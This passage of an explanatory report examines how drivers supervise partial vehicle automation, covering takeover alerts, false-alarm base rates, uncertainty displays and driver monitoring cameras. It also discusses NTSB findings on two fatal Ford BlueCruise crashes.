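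Directional sound looks more promising as a way to guide the eyes. In a simulator experiment with 48 people, reported in *Guiding Drivers’ Visual Attention during Transition from Vehicle Automation*, Arabian (2026) found that directional sounds led drivers to look at the critical part of the road sooner, start steering earlier and turn less sharply than sounds without a direction. Playing the sound before the visual information appeared also helped, giving drivers a moment to respond before the display took their attention. Getting a driver to look somewhere is safer than telling her to steer there, because she can check whether the lane is occupied before she steers.

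#### Tones and speech

Speech can convey much more information than a tone, but it takes longer. "Take over, stopped car in your lane" takes about two seconds to say, and by then many of Yun and Yang's participants had already reacted to a tone. Speech therefore seems suited to planned handovers, and tones to emergencies.

There is little direct evidence on voice alerts. Yun and Yang describe an experiment by Hester, Lee and Dyre in which 24 drivers received no alert, a sound, or a voice whose words were irrelevant to the task. More drivers avoided a collision when they heard the voice. The meaning of the words cannot explain this, so perhaps a human voice is harder to ignore. With so few participants, the result only justifies running a larger comparison.

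A signal can also convey urgency. The guidance that Yun and Yang followed recommends red for the most urgent warnings, rapid flashing, and a sound 15 to 30 decibels louder than the cabin but below 90 decibels. People generally experience combined signals as more urgent than single ones, and the 1,692 respondents to a survey were more likely to want a combination when the takeover was urgent. This is an argument for keeping the strongest combination for emergencies. If a car also uses it for every motorway exit, the driver cannot tell from the signal how fast she has to act.

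#### One request or three

When the end of a motorway section is predictable minutes ahead, the car can issue its takeover request in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports an experiment in which 32 people approached freeway exits in a simulator. Some requests came in a single stage, and others came in three: information about the coming exit, a warning, then a command to take over. The car delivered the requests by speech, moving graphics or both.

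With a three-stage warning, participants looked at the road sooner, took over faster once they began, and were better prepared. They also trusted the system more and reported a lower mental workload. The benefit was greatest for women and for people who waited for the final command before responding. Those who waited appear to have used the earlier stages to prepare.

Some of the benefit of staging may come from hearing about the exit earlier, so a single early request might provide some of it too. But drivers can easily put off a single request and then forget it, as the previous section described, and a later command deals with that. Staging doesn't help when a crash comes into view five seconds ahead.

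### Why most warnings of a rare failure can be false

A driver who notices a takeover request still has to believe it. Suppose a car checks for failures at regular intervals, and one interval in 1,000 contains a failure. Its detector catches 99% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1% of the intervals without one. Over 100,000 intervals, it catches 99 of the 100 failures and gives 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 intervals. Only 99 of the 1,098 warnings, or about 9%, are true.

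In general, if p is the share of intervals with a failure, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate,

share of warnings that are true = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The detector in this example is very good, with a sensitivity (d′) of 4.65, compared with 2.93 for the watcher at the start of the earlier example. Most of its warnings are still false because failures are so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary intervals produces more false alarms than there are failures. Its designers can raise the warning threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more failures. The table shows this trade-off for the same detector, assuming the normal distributions of signal detection theory.

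| False alarm rate | Failures caught out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 intervals | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 10 | 89% |

A warning helps only if the driver responds to it, so an engineer who counts only missed failures could choose the less safe setting. The first row misses the fewest failures, just one, but ten out of eleven of its warnings are false alarms. If the driver answers every warning in the last row, she responds to 82 failures. To do better with the first row, she would have to answer more than 83% of its warnings.

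It is uncertain how far false requests would lead drivers to stop responding. Chu and colleagues note that drivers may switch off alarms that annoy them, and that a signal's reliability affects trust and long-term reliance. But every request in their experiment was genuine, and a real obstacle or exit also followed the requests in Yun and Yang's experiment and in *Take-over again*. These experiments can show whether drivers notice a request, but not whether they would still act on one after many false ones.

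The two kinds of ignored warning need different remedies. A second signal helps a driver who did not notice the first, as when Yun and Yang added a beep or a vibration to the icon. A driver who has learned to distrust the system needs fewer false alarms. A louder or more startling alarm might only encourage her to turn it off.

A false takeover request can be dangerous even when the driver ignores it, because under the UN rules the car then slows to a stop, possibly in a motorway lane.

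### Participants who were waiting for the request

People in these experiments knew that takeover requests were coming. In *Take-over again*, they received 18 requests, one every 1.5 to 2 minutes, and were told to take the wheel in both hands and avoid the obstacle. Chu and colleagues also gave each person 18 requests, in three 15-minute drives. Yun and Yang left longer gaps, averaging about five and a half minutes, but still gave nine requests after three practice drives.

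Drivers who expect a warning respond faster, and their expectation can also distort the comparison between signals. Someone waiting for a vibration will notice a faint one, so the experiments probably understate how often a weak signal would fail in ordinary use. Combined signals may therefore help more on the road than the pooled averages suggest, because their main advantage could be reaching drivers who would otherwise miss the request. The simulators also removed some of the danger. In *Take-over again*, participants could drive straight through the stationary car, so they had less reason to brake hard or check the next lane.

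The test also could not show whether untrained drivers would understand the vibration, because every participant had learned what it meant beforehand. An owner who first feels her seat shake eight months after buying the car may wonder whether she has a flat tyre. A displayed or spoken "take over" would make the meaning clear.

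## Can continuous feedback keep an operator engaged before a warning is needed?

Continuous feedback lets a driver follow what the system is doing as she goes, just as she can hear an engine labouring on a hill. An alert interrupts her at one moment, usually because something is already wrong, and she has to stop what she is doing and work out what it means. If continuous feedback works, she already understands much of the situation when a takeover request comes. A Level 2 car may never issue such a request, so the feedback could be the only help she gets.

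### Norman's argument about silent automation

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) that people blame automation for accidents caused by poor feedback. The paper, published in 1990, relies mostly on cases from aviation.

In one, a three-engined airliner was losing fuel from one wing at 35,000 feet. The autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel to compensate for the growing imbalance. The captain noticed that the wheel was turned well to the right only after the flight engineer mentioned that the level was falling in a tank that was not supposed to be in use. Norman suggests that if the first officer had been flying by hand, he would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier.

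In another case, which involved no automation, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. His silence did not alarm the first officer because he rarely answered callouts anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman blamed the silence rather than the automation, since a silent human can cause the same trouble as a silent autopilot.

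That shows a lack of feedback can be enough to cause an accident, but not that more feedback would have prevented one. The fuel leak casts doubt on that, because the wheel had been turning in full view of the crew. Norman later took part in an informal replay in a NASA simulator, where the second officer missed the wheel again despite having read the incident report. Norman accepts that the information was available and that nothing drew attention to it. He wants feedback that is more like a colleague's remark, which is more selective than a gauge and less abrupt than an alarm. He thought any competent programmer could produce such a remark for a known problem, such as a wheel that keeps turning. Nobody knew how to do it for problems that hadn't been anticipated, and existing attempts tended to result in nagging.

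Feedback also does not address other causes, such as complacency. The drivers in Gothenburg might have steered if something had made it clear that the car was not going to brake, but they would still have come to rely on it. In a later essay about cars, Norman himself gives complacency as the reason automation is most dangerous when nearly complete.

### Steering together

One way to keep a driver informed is to leave her part of the work. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both turn the same steering wheel, and each can feel or measure what the other is doing. Suppose a bend requires 4 newton-metres of torque at the wheel and the car supplies 3. The driver supplies the rest:

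driver's torque = torque needed − car's torque

The driver normally contributes 1 newton-metre of steering torque. If the car fails to detect the bend, she has to contribute 4 to stay in the lane, and she feels the change because she is already steering. If the car steers the wrong way, she feels the wheel pull against her. With full automatic steering she contributes nothing, so she has to notice the same failures by eye.

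Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer tested shared steering in a driving simulator in 2012. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) reports that shared steering improved measures of safety and reduced variation in steering. Mulder and his colleagues also expected shared control to preserve engagement, situation awareness and skill better than supervision does. This is plausible, since shared control replaces passive watching with action. But steadier steering is not evidence for that expectation, because a driver could follow the car's gentle pushes without thinking much about the road.

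The wheel also gives feedback only about steering. If a car had stopped ahead on a straight motorway, the wheel would feel normal until the impact. An accelerator pedal that pushed back as the gap closed could provide the missing feedback, but only if the sensors had detected the stopped car.

### Showing how uncertain the system is

An uncertainty display is meant to bring the driver's attention back when the automation is more likely to fail. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol of a face with an uncertain expression, which appeared on the instrument panel in unclear situations. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision than those without it.

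Tove Helldin and colleagues used seven bars instead in a 2013 experiment. Drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than the control group but still took over faster. This is a good result at Level 3, but it would be worrying at Level 2 because the driver would be watching less in reliance on a display that might be wrong.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues describe such a display in more detail in *Automation Transparency*. Thirty-four people rode in a simulated Level 3 car at 70 mph for 20 minutes while searching for targets on a tablet. Intermittent fog cut visibility from about a kilometre to as little as 91 metres. Only one group of participants saw a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel, with a number beside it that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. At the end of the drive, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request 7 seconds before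 it would have hit a stationary vehicle.

| Average | With heartbeat display | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The difference in first input was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. The display seems to have improved what drivers did after taking over more than how soon they started. Drivers who had it probably understood the situation better beforehand. When the fog set in, they shifted about 22 percentage points of their looking time from the tablet to the road, while the control group barely changed. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the experimenters froze the simulation.

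Some of the benefit may have come from an alert, because the screen flashed red for half a second whenever the heart rate went up. The experiment can't separate the effect of this flash from that of the continuous display. The display also took up some of the drivers' attention, drawing 12% of their gaze before the takeover request.

A larger worry is that the system's uncertainty predicted the only failure. Real automation also fails when it registers no difficulty at all. Take an invented driver who watches the road 60% of the time without a display. With one, she watches 90% of the time when it shows uncertainty and 40% when it shows confidence. If u is the share of failures that occur while the display shows uncertainty, the share that begin while she is watching is

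0.9u + 0.4(1 − u) = 0.4 + 0.5u

This is above 60% only if u is more than 0.4. In the fog experiment u was 1, the best possible case. When a car drives with high confidence towards an obstacle it has not detected, u is 0, and the display has made the driver less likely to be watching. A carmaker needs to know u for its own system before it can claim that the display helps.

Another type of display might deal better with undetected obstacles. Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee showed drivers how adaptive cruise control was responding to the vehicle ahead, including the time gap and closing speed, and found benefits. If a driver can see a car through the windscreen but not on such a display, she can tell that the system has not detected it. She has to compare the two to notice this, so the display helps only a driver who is already looking.

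### Sound, light and movement

The heartbeat display took up drivers' attention because they had to look at it. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can follow at the edge of their attention. Drawing on Shoshana Zuboff's research, Norman describes paper mill operators who moved from the factory floor to a soundproofed control room. On the floor they could smell, hear and feel the process, and the meters did not give them the same information.

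A car could restore something similar with a hum whose pitch changes with the system's uncertainty, a strip of light below the windscreen that changes colour, or a seat that pulses faster as conditions get worse. Sunlight would wash out the strip of light, and the hum and pulses have the same limits as sound and vibration in takeover requests. Constant pulsing might also make it harder to notice a takeover request from the same seat.

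The car's own movement may be a better signal because the driver feels it anyway. In a simulation by Price and colleagues (2016), the car kept closer to the centre of the lane or wandered further from it depending on its capability, and drivers' trust changed in response. Norman proposed in 2007 that a car could steer precisely while feeling loose and wobbly to the driver, so that she would take more care. Cabrall and colleagues note that this kind of design is arguably deceptive. If the car always felt wobbly, the driver also could not tell from its movement when it was really having trouble.

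### A hint before the request

Advisory warnings come closest to the remark Norman wanted from a colleague. In *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues (2022) matched the warning to what the driver was doing. About 40 seconds before a takeover request, a driver playing a phone game received a text message, one watching a film felt the seat vibrate, one reading heard a voice, and one in conversation saw a message on the windscreen. In a second session, the same drivers heard a voice whatever they were doing.

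The 19 people in the analysis took over faster with the matched warnings, and 17 of them found these gentler, though four called them disruptive or too urgent. Every session included advisory warnings, so the experiment compares two kinds and can't show how much advisory warnings help compared with none. Participants who were reading heard a voice in both sessions, so matching can't have helped them. Some of the statistics are also unreliable. The paper describes an effect on stress as significant but reports p = 0.42, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

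A real car would struggle to give hints this early. The simulated car issued its takeover requests 5 seconds, or about 111 metres, before the hazard, and a hint 40 seconds earlier comes about a kilometre before it. This was possible because the experimenters knew where they had put the fallen trees. A real car would have to rely on general signs of danger, such as fog, roadworks on the map or reports from vehicles ahead, and most of its hints would be false alarms. A false hint is less harmful than a false takeover request because the driver only has to look up, but she may still learn to ignore the hints.

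### Giving the driver something to do

Continuous feedback is meant to make monitoring easier. Another approach is to change the job itself, either by reducing the amount of monitoring or by giving the operator more to do while monitoring. Cabrall and colleagues sorted the possible approaches into six groups and had three researchers assign 34 papers to them, allowing second choices. Only two of the papers were about cars.

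| Approach | Papers covering it | What experiments have found |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid supervision altogether | under 5% | Indirect support from studies of how supervision fails |
| Supervise less, for example with turns of manual control | about half | Better monitoring after a manual turn |
| Change how the job feels, for example with shared steering | under 20% | Steadier steering; engagement expected |
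| Train, reward or select people | about half | More cooperative driving when it earned points |
| Support understanding, for example with uncertainty displays | about 70% or more | Wider safety margins in simulators |
| Tie information to the surroundings, for example the gap ahead | about 70% or more | Benefits with adaptive cruise control |

The percentages measure what researchers recommend, which is a poor guide to what works. The search was for papers on keeping people attentive, so it would tend to miss any that opposed having a supervisor. The groups also overlap. All three raters made the same first choice for only six papers, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.21 and 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

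Some direct evidence supports returning manual control to the operator from time to time. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people monitored the automation better after a period of doing the task themselves. But when Scallen and colleagues alternated manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, people had to work harder with the shorter cycles, although they also performed better.

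The timing of the return also matters. Merat and colleagues compared a system that returned control on a fixed schedule with one that returned it when the driver had looked away for too long. Drivers controlled the car better on the fixed schedule, which makes sense because the other system returned control when they were least prepared. Each return is itself a takeover, and drivers may need 20 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, so a driver given control for half a minute could spend most of that time recovering.

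Leaving small decisions to the driver avoids the handover. In a simulator study by Lütteken and colleagues, the car steered and controlled its speed, but the driver decided on lane changes and could earn points for letting others in. Drivers became more cooperative. This does not show that they would also have noticed a stopped car sooner, though deciding on a lane change at least requires looking at the traffic. Pressing a button every few minutes to prove that one is awake does not require this, and can become a habit. Approving a lane change that the car proposes is somewhere between the two in how much it engages the driver, since Endsley and Kiris found that people understand a situation better when they make more of the decisions.

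Permitting another activity might prevent boredom, as Mackworth's telephone call did. Conversation is the most promising because it leaves the eyes and hands free. Pakdamanian's participants took over sooner after talking than after playing the phone game. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) instead presents three designs for Level 3 that put the driver's activity on a head-up display and use the system's uncertainty to guide her gaze to the road. Reading on the windscreen would be hard to justify at Level 2, because the driver would be facing the road but paying attention to the text.

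### Fading signals, extra trust and lost comfort

People stop noticing signals that are always there. The crew with the fuel leak had either stopped noticing the control wheel or never noticed it. Kunze and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Large and colleagues in which people who monitored an uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. Laboratory tests make such displays look more effective than they are, because the fog went through several levels in 20 minutes, while a real car might show high confidence for weeks. A designer can make important changes more noticeable, as the red flash did, but the feedback then becomes an alert and has the same problem with false alarms.

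A richer display may also create more trust than the system deserves. Beller's participants trusted the automation more when it had the uncertainty symbol, although the symbol did not improve its driving. Some of that extra trust was reasonable, since a system that shows when it is unreliable is safer to rely on. In online video studies with 280 and 238 people, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) found that showing the car's planned path also increased trust. Neither result shows that people trusted too much. In the fog experiment, trust fell as visibility got worse, but only among those with the display, as a designer would hope. A planned path could even correct misplaced trust if the driver saw it running straight through a stopped car, but it might reassure her if she only glanced at it.

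Comfort is harder to protect. Participants with the heartbeat display reported more effort and found fewer targets on the tablet, even in clear weather when they had little reason to worry. Shared steering means giving up hands-free driving, which is much of BlueCruise's appeal. Three minutes of manual driving after every 20 minutes of automation would make 13% of the journey manual. Buyers may accept some of this, as Beller's participants did when they preferred the car with the symbol, but a carmaker risks losing sales if its system demands more of the driver than a rival's. In 2019, Cabrall and colleagues could still cite Ford's decision to skip the levels of automation that need constant supervision, but Ford now sells BlueCruise, which needs it.

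### After the first drive

Little of this evidence covers weeks of use. Kunze's participants practised for 30 to 40 minutes and then used the display for one 20-minute drive. Pakdamanian's participants came to the laboratory once for about two hours and took over up to 32 times. Like the participants in the warning experiments, both groups had just learned what the signals meant and expected to need them.

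Longer use could change the results in either direction. Drivers might learn to interpret a hum or a pull on the wheel without effort, as they do the sound of an engine, which would reduce the extra workload. They might also stop noticing these signals or turn them off. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep making the effort to watch a display while the car drives safely. To test these possibilities, researchers would have to follow owners for months, record where they look as the system's uncertainty changes, and compare them with owners of the same car without the display.

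## Can a system tell whether its supervisor is paying attention?

Feedback about the car helps a driver only if she takes it in. A driver monitoring system uses sensors to estimate whether she is paying attention, and the car reminds her when she seems not to be. The sensors can measure only her body, so the system infers her attention from the position of her hands, head and eyes.

### What the sensors measure

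BlueCruise checks the driver's attention using two common methods. In hands-on mode, a sensor measures the turning force (torque) the driver applies to the wheel, and the first warning comes after 15 seconds without any. In both hands-on and hands-free modes, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns her gaze to a zone, such as the centre screen, the footwells or the windscreen, and counts her as attentive only when she is looking at the windscreen zone.

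According to the NTSB, when a driver in the 2022 cars looked elsewhere for 5 seconds without a break, a message appeared on the instrument panel with a chime. If the driver was already looking at the panel, there was no chime for the first 3 seconds. If the driver still did not look up, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally it braked, either to 10 km/h or, if it could not detect the lane lines, to a stop. A 0.2-second look at the windscreen was enough to restart the five-second timer.

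A designer can also add a lock-out, which makes the automation unavailable for a time after repeated or ignored warnings.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Something is applying force to the wheel | Where the driver is looking, and whether the force comes from a hand or a weight |
| Head position | Which way she is facing | Whether her eyes have dropped to a phone |
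| Gaze | Which zone her eyes point at | Whether something nearer is in the way, and what she makes of the scene |
| Eyelids | Long or frequent closures, a sign of sleepiness | Whether she is awake but thinking of something else |

BlueCruise's camera system did not check for drowsiness. Ford had a separate feature that inferred drowsiness from irregular steering, but it worked only when the driver steered by hand. Boredom is most likely to make a driver sleepy when the automation is steering.

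None of these measures shows whether the driver understands what is about to happen. The drivers in Gothenburg who watched the obstacle and waited for the car to act would have passed every test in the table.

### San Antonio: four seconds out of five

The Ford driver in San Antonio was driving home to Houston at night and following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. He had bought the car new and knew BlueCruise well, and police saw no sign that he had been drinking. The Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit road, and he could have seen it for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid it.

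The car warned him twice for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning he was about 270 metres from the Honda, travelling at nearly 75 mph. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 m/s², can stop from that speed in about 150 metres.

The monitoring system kept a record of his gaze for the last 5 seconds:

| Looking at | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s |
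| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the screen for 4 of those 5 seconds, yet the system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He never looked away for 5 seconds at a time, and each glance at the road restarted the timer.

He did not recognise the danger, so he did not brake. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Laboratory work cited by the NTSB helps explain this. People could detect sudden, obvious hazards in less than half a second when half of the traffic scenes contained a hazard, but when only 1% did, they missed 57% of the hazards after a brief view. A driver on a quiet motorway has little reason to expect a stopped car, so he needs a longer look.

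The camera also took one photograph, 2 seconds before impact. The driver's head was on or near the headrest, his left eye looked closed and his right eye was partly open. According to the gaze record, he was looking at the screen at that moment, and lowered eyes can look closed, but the photograph alone could also show a man falling asleep. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. A measure of eyelid closure would have been just as ambiguous.

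The Honda driver's drinking may have played a part. His blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, phone in hand

In the Philadelphia crash, the system warned the driver once, 26 seconds before impact, and she was looking ahead again 3 seconds later. For the last 5 seconds before impact, the camera recorded her gaze as on the windscreen, and the system rated her attentive with high confidence.

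The photograph from 2 seconds before impact shows the driver upright with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in the same model of car and had him look at a phone there. The system consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera pointed at his face from below, so it could not detect anything between the top of the wheel and the glass.

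The NTSB concluded that the driver was probably using her phone and had chosen a position for it that would avoid warnings. The phone use is likely but unproven, because her records show no call or text at the time and investigators could not examine the phone. The claim that she chose the position to avoid warnings is weaker, since the top of the wheel is also a comfortable place to rest a phone.

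She was also drunk. Investigators estimated that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, based on a hospital test about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania's legal limit for driving is 0.08. Cannabis may have impaired her further. BlueCruise's camera checked only for distraction, so she could pass its eye check however much she had drunk.

Her speed left her much less time to react. She was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. With no traffic in the way, she could have seen the stopped cars from at least 160 metres. From that distance, with the same firm braking as before, she would have had to react within about 2.6 seconds to stop in time. At 45 mph she would have had 6.5 seconds. Another car swerved out of her lane shortly before the crash and may have blocked her view for part of the approach, but the swerve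 would have warned anyone watching. The drivers of both stopped cars died, one whose car had broken down and one who had stopped to help.

### "No quality defects"

Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is consistent with the investigators' findings, but they mainly criticised the design.

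Ford designed the cruise control not to slow, above 65 mph, for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving, in order to avoid phantom braking for bridges and signs. Emergency braking was a separate system that required high confidence that an obstacle was real. In Philadelphia the car first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale of five. So in both crashes the equipment could work as designed and still leave the driver as the only safeguard. The owner's manual contained an instruction to drivers to keep their eyes on the road, but did not mention the 65 mph limit.

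Ford knew before the launch that drivers could misunderstand such systems. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019 in which some test drivers stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings. Jacobs's *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* reports that in one early trial, which used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, 80% of participants missed important cues when the system disengaged. Ford says it then improved the displays and messages and has seen no sign of confusion since the launch.

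Confusion does not seem to explain the San Antonio crash, because that driver understood the system. His case better fits Ford's other explanation, that most incidents came from inattention or misuse. Jacobs reports that Ford gave this explanation to NHTSA, which opened its own investigation after the crashes, and said its safeguards had worked as designed. But the camera was there to prevent inattention. Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and pointed to more than half a billion miles of use. That mileage cannot show how safe the system is when drivers are not paying attention.

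### Would stricter monitoring have helped?

The NTSB compares the monitoring system in the two Fords with the requirements of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars. Euro NCAP requires more of a monitoring system before it gives a car top marks.

| | The two Fords | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3 s |
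| Repeated short looks away | No warning | Warning after 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that restarts the timer | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held high on the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

To compare the two sets of rules, suppose a driver looks away for as long as she can without a warning, then looks at the road just long enough to restart the timer. If A is the longest total time away and R is the look that resets it, the share of time she can spend looking away is

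A / (A + R)

In the Fords, a determined driver can look away for 5 of every 5.2 seconds, or 96% of the time. Under Euro NCAP's rule she can look away for at most 10 of every 12 seconds, or 83%, and closer to 80% once she breaks up the ten seconds to keep each look away under three. That is still most of the time, but the stricter rule makes her take a proper look at the road about every 12 seconds.

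It is less clear that the European rule would have saved the Honda's driver. The NTSB calculates that the Ford driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That total seems to include the look that triggered the first warning, though most of that look came before the 30 seconds began. Without that look, the gaze records show at least 10 seconds. If he looked at the road for 2 seconds between the warnings, the European count would have restarted. It might then have reached 10 seconds only in the last few seconds, or not at all. The three-second limit would have helped more, because the second warning would have come at least 2 seconds earlier.

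He had already received two warnings, though, and was looking at the screen again within 3 seconds of the second, so a third might have had as little effect. After several warnings in a short time, the car could slow down or make the automation unavailable for the rest of the trip. But a lock-out hands the driving to someone the system has just flagged as inattentive, and it would have left the drunk driver in Philadelphia driving manually. It would therefore need to begin with a safe handover or a stop.

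The NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring in every new car with partial automation, and asked Ford to improve its own system in new vehicles. Both requests have the same three parts:

- The system should warn about short looks away that add up over a longer period.
- It should distinguish a look at the road from a look at something in front of it, such as a phone.
- It should use more than one sense from the first warning onwards, and time its warnings to keep looks away short.

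It also repeated an earlier request that NHTSA require all new cars to have technology that can detect a drunk driver and prevent or limit driving. Its recommendations are not binding. In 2020 it had asked NHTSA and SAE to develop standards for driver monitoring, and SAE never responded.

#### The European rule

The European Union has gone further and made monitoring compulsory. New models have had to include a distraction warning since 2024, and all new cars have had to since July 2026. Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that this has made direct driver monitoring standard equipment in one of the world's largest car markets.

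The law requires the car to monitor the driver's gaze and warn her when it detects distraction, both in manual driving and under partial automation. BlueCruise's camera checked for distraction only while BlueCruise was on. Carmakers can sell cars in Europe without meeting Euro NCAP's separate requirements.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers may respond to a reminder by paying more attention, or they may learn how little they have to do to stop it. The clearest evidence of the second response comes from systems that require hands on the wheel. In a Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, which the NTSB reported on in 2017, the car had been steering itself for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

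Frequent reminders are also normal. Mueller and colleagues found in 2025 that drivers using hands-on partial automation received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at motorway speed. Some of these warnings may have been wrong because the driver's hand was resting on the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect. Even when the warning was correct, almost always nothing bad followed, so drivers can learn that letting go is harmless.

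The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has rated the safeguards in partial automation since 2024. Its tests check how accurately a system tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a driver holding an object the size of a phone, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it. Drivers who find the reminders annoying can use such a weight to defeat the sensor and keep the automation on. Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, also publishes ratings, and the two organisations sometimes disagree about the same car. According to the NTSB, both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals. BlueCruise could rank well and still have the weaknesses seen in the two crashes, since its rivals may have been worse.

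In a 2024 IIHS survey, owners of cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other activities while using partial automation than while driving by hand, and thought it was safer to do so. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another, and owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing other activities more often. The survey relied on self-reports, and people who already wanted to use their phones may have been drawn to particular cars. Still, the range suggests that a system's design and marketing affect how much drivers trust it, regardless of how its camera monitors them.

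The NTSB therefore regards monitoring as only part of the solution and prefers systems designed to keep the driver engaged. It cites 2024 work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura in which shared steering held the lane less precisely but improved driver engagement. Earlier studies of shared steering lacked this kind of evidence. The finding applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel, so it offers little to carmakers selling hands-free driving.

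### From attention to readiness

Some researchers want to predict how well a driver would take over, which is more useful than knowing where she is looking. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) combined measurements of how people handled a car in a driving simulator, their heart rate, their skin conductance, and activity in the front of the brain, which they recorded with light. Each participant faced two kinds of hazard, a moving pedestrian and a crash blocking the road, under three conditions: no other task, a conversation, and a memory task.

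The kind of hazard had the largest effect on how drivers responded. They reacted more slowly and less consistently to the pedestrian than to the crash. The other tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car, and the bodily measures did not change consistently from task to task.

A camera pointed at the driver therefore can't provide all the information needed to predict a takeover. If the same driver in the same state responds differently to a pedestrian and a crash, a readiness score based on her state alone will be wrong for at least one of them. The system would also have to use data from its outward sensors. That could work for a hazard the car has recognised, but not for an obstacle the sensors have missed, which is the case that matters most at Level 2.

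The driver's state may still matter despite this result. Conversation and memory tasks mainly occupy the mind, and a driver reading a phone might have done much worse. A longer manoeuvre is also not necessarily a worse one. Waiting for a pedestrian to cross takes longer than steering around a wreck, so part of the difference between the hazards might have appeared even in perfectly prepared drivers.

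Azimi and colleagues also describe earlier research in which drivers who felt they had less spare capacity took longer to take over. This suggests that people know something about their own readiness that sensors miss, though repeatedly asking them about it would add another interruption.

### The privacy objection

A camera that can detect a driver using her phone can also produce evidence against her. Each of the two Fords stored a photograph of its driver and a record of the driver's gaze, and both were sending data to Ford on whether the driver was looking at the road. Police, insurers and employers might want such records. The privacy objection becomes stronger as monitoring improves, because a system that detects alcohol or sleepiness has to infer more about the person than one that detects a turned head.

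One reply is that a warning does not require a permanent recording. BlueCruise's monitoring module saved data only after a trigger such as a crash or sudden braking, and kept only the 5 seconds before it and the 1 second after. This addresses the worry about constant recording inside the car, but not the one about data sent to the manufacturer. Drivers had to agree to share data when they first activated BlueCruise, though they could withdraw later and keep using it. Ford removes identifying details when it analyses the data in bulk, but it can still link records to a particular car for an investigation.

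Another reply is that people outside the car also have an interest in the record. The driver in San Antonio told Ford he was "definitely paying attention to the road". Without the gaze data, the Honda driver's family would have had little evidence to dispute that. Such data would also help a driver who really had been watching to prove it. This justifies keeping a few seconds of data after a crash, but not sending a manufacturer the gaze data from every ordinary journey.

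## Do the findings from driving hold for aircraft, air defence, ships and remotely supervised vehicles?

Most of the measurements so far come from one person sitting in one car. Experiments on takeovers usually assume six things:

- One person supervises one machine.
- She is inside it and can see what is ahead.
- She has a few seconds to act.
- The system detects when it is reaching its limits and asks for help.
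- She knows the manual task well and practises it often.
- Stopping is usually safer than carrying on.

One of these assumptions already fails for Level 2 cars, which may never issue a takeover request. More of them fail for other machines, as this rough comparison shows.

| | Airliner | Patriot air defence | Ship holding its position | Remotely assisted car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person per machine | No, at least two pilots | No, a crew and several launchers | Roughly | No, many cars per person |
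| Person on the spot | Yes | At a console | Yes | No |
| Seconds to act | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely, once the car has stopped |
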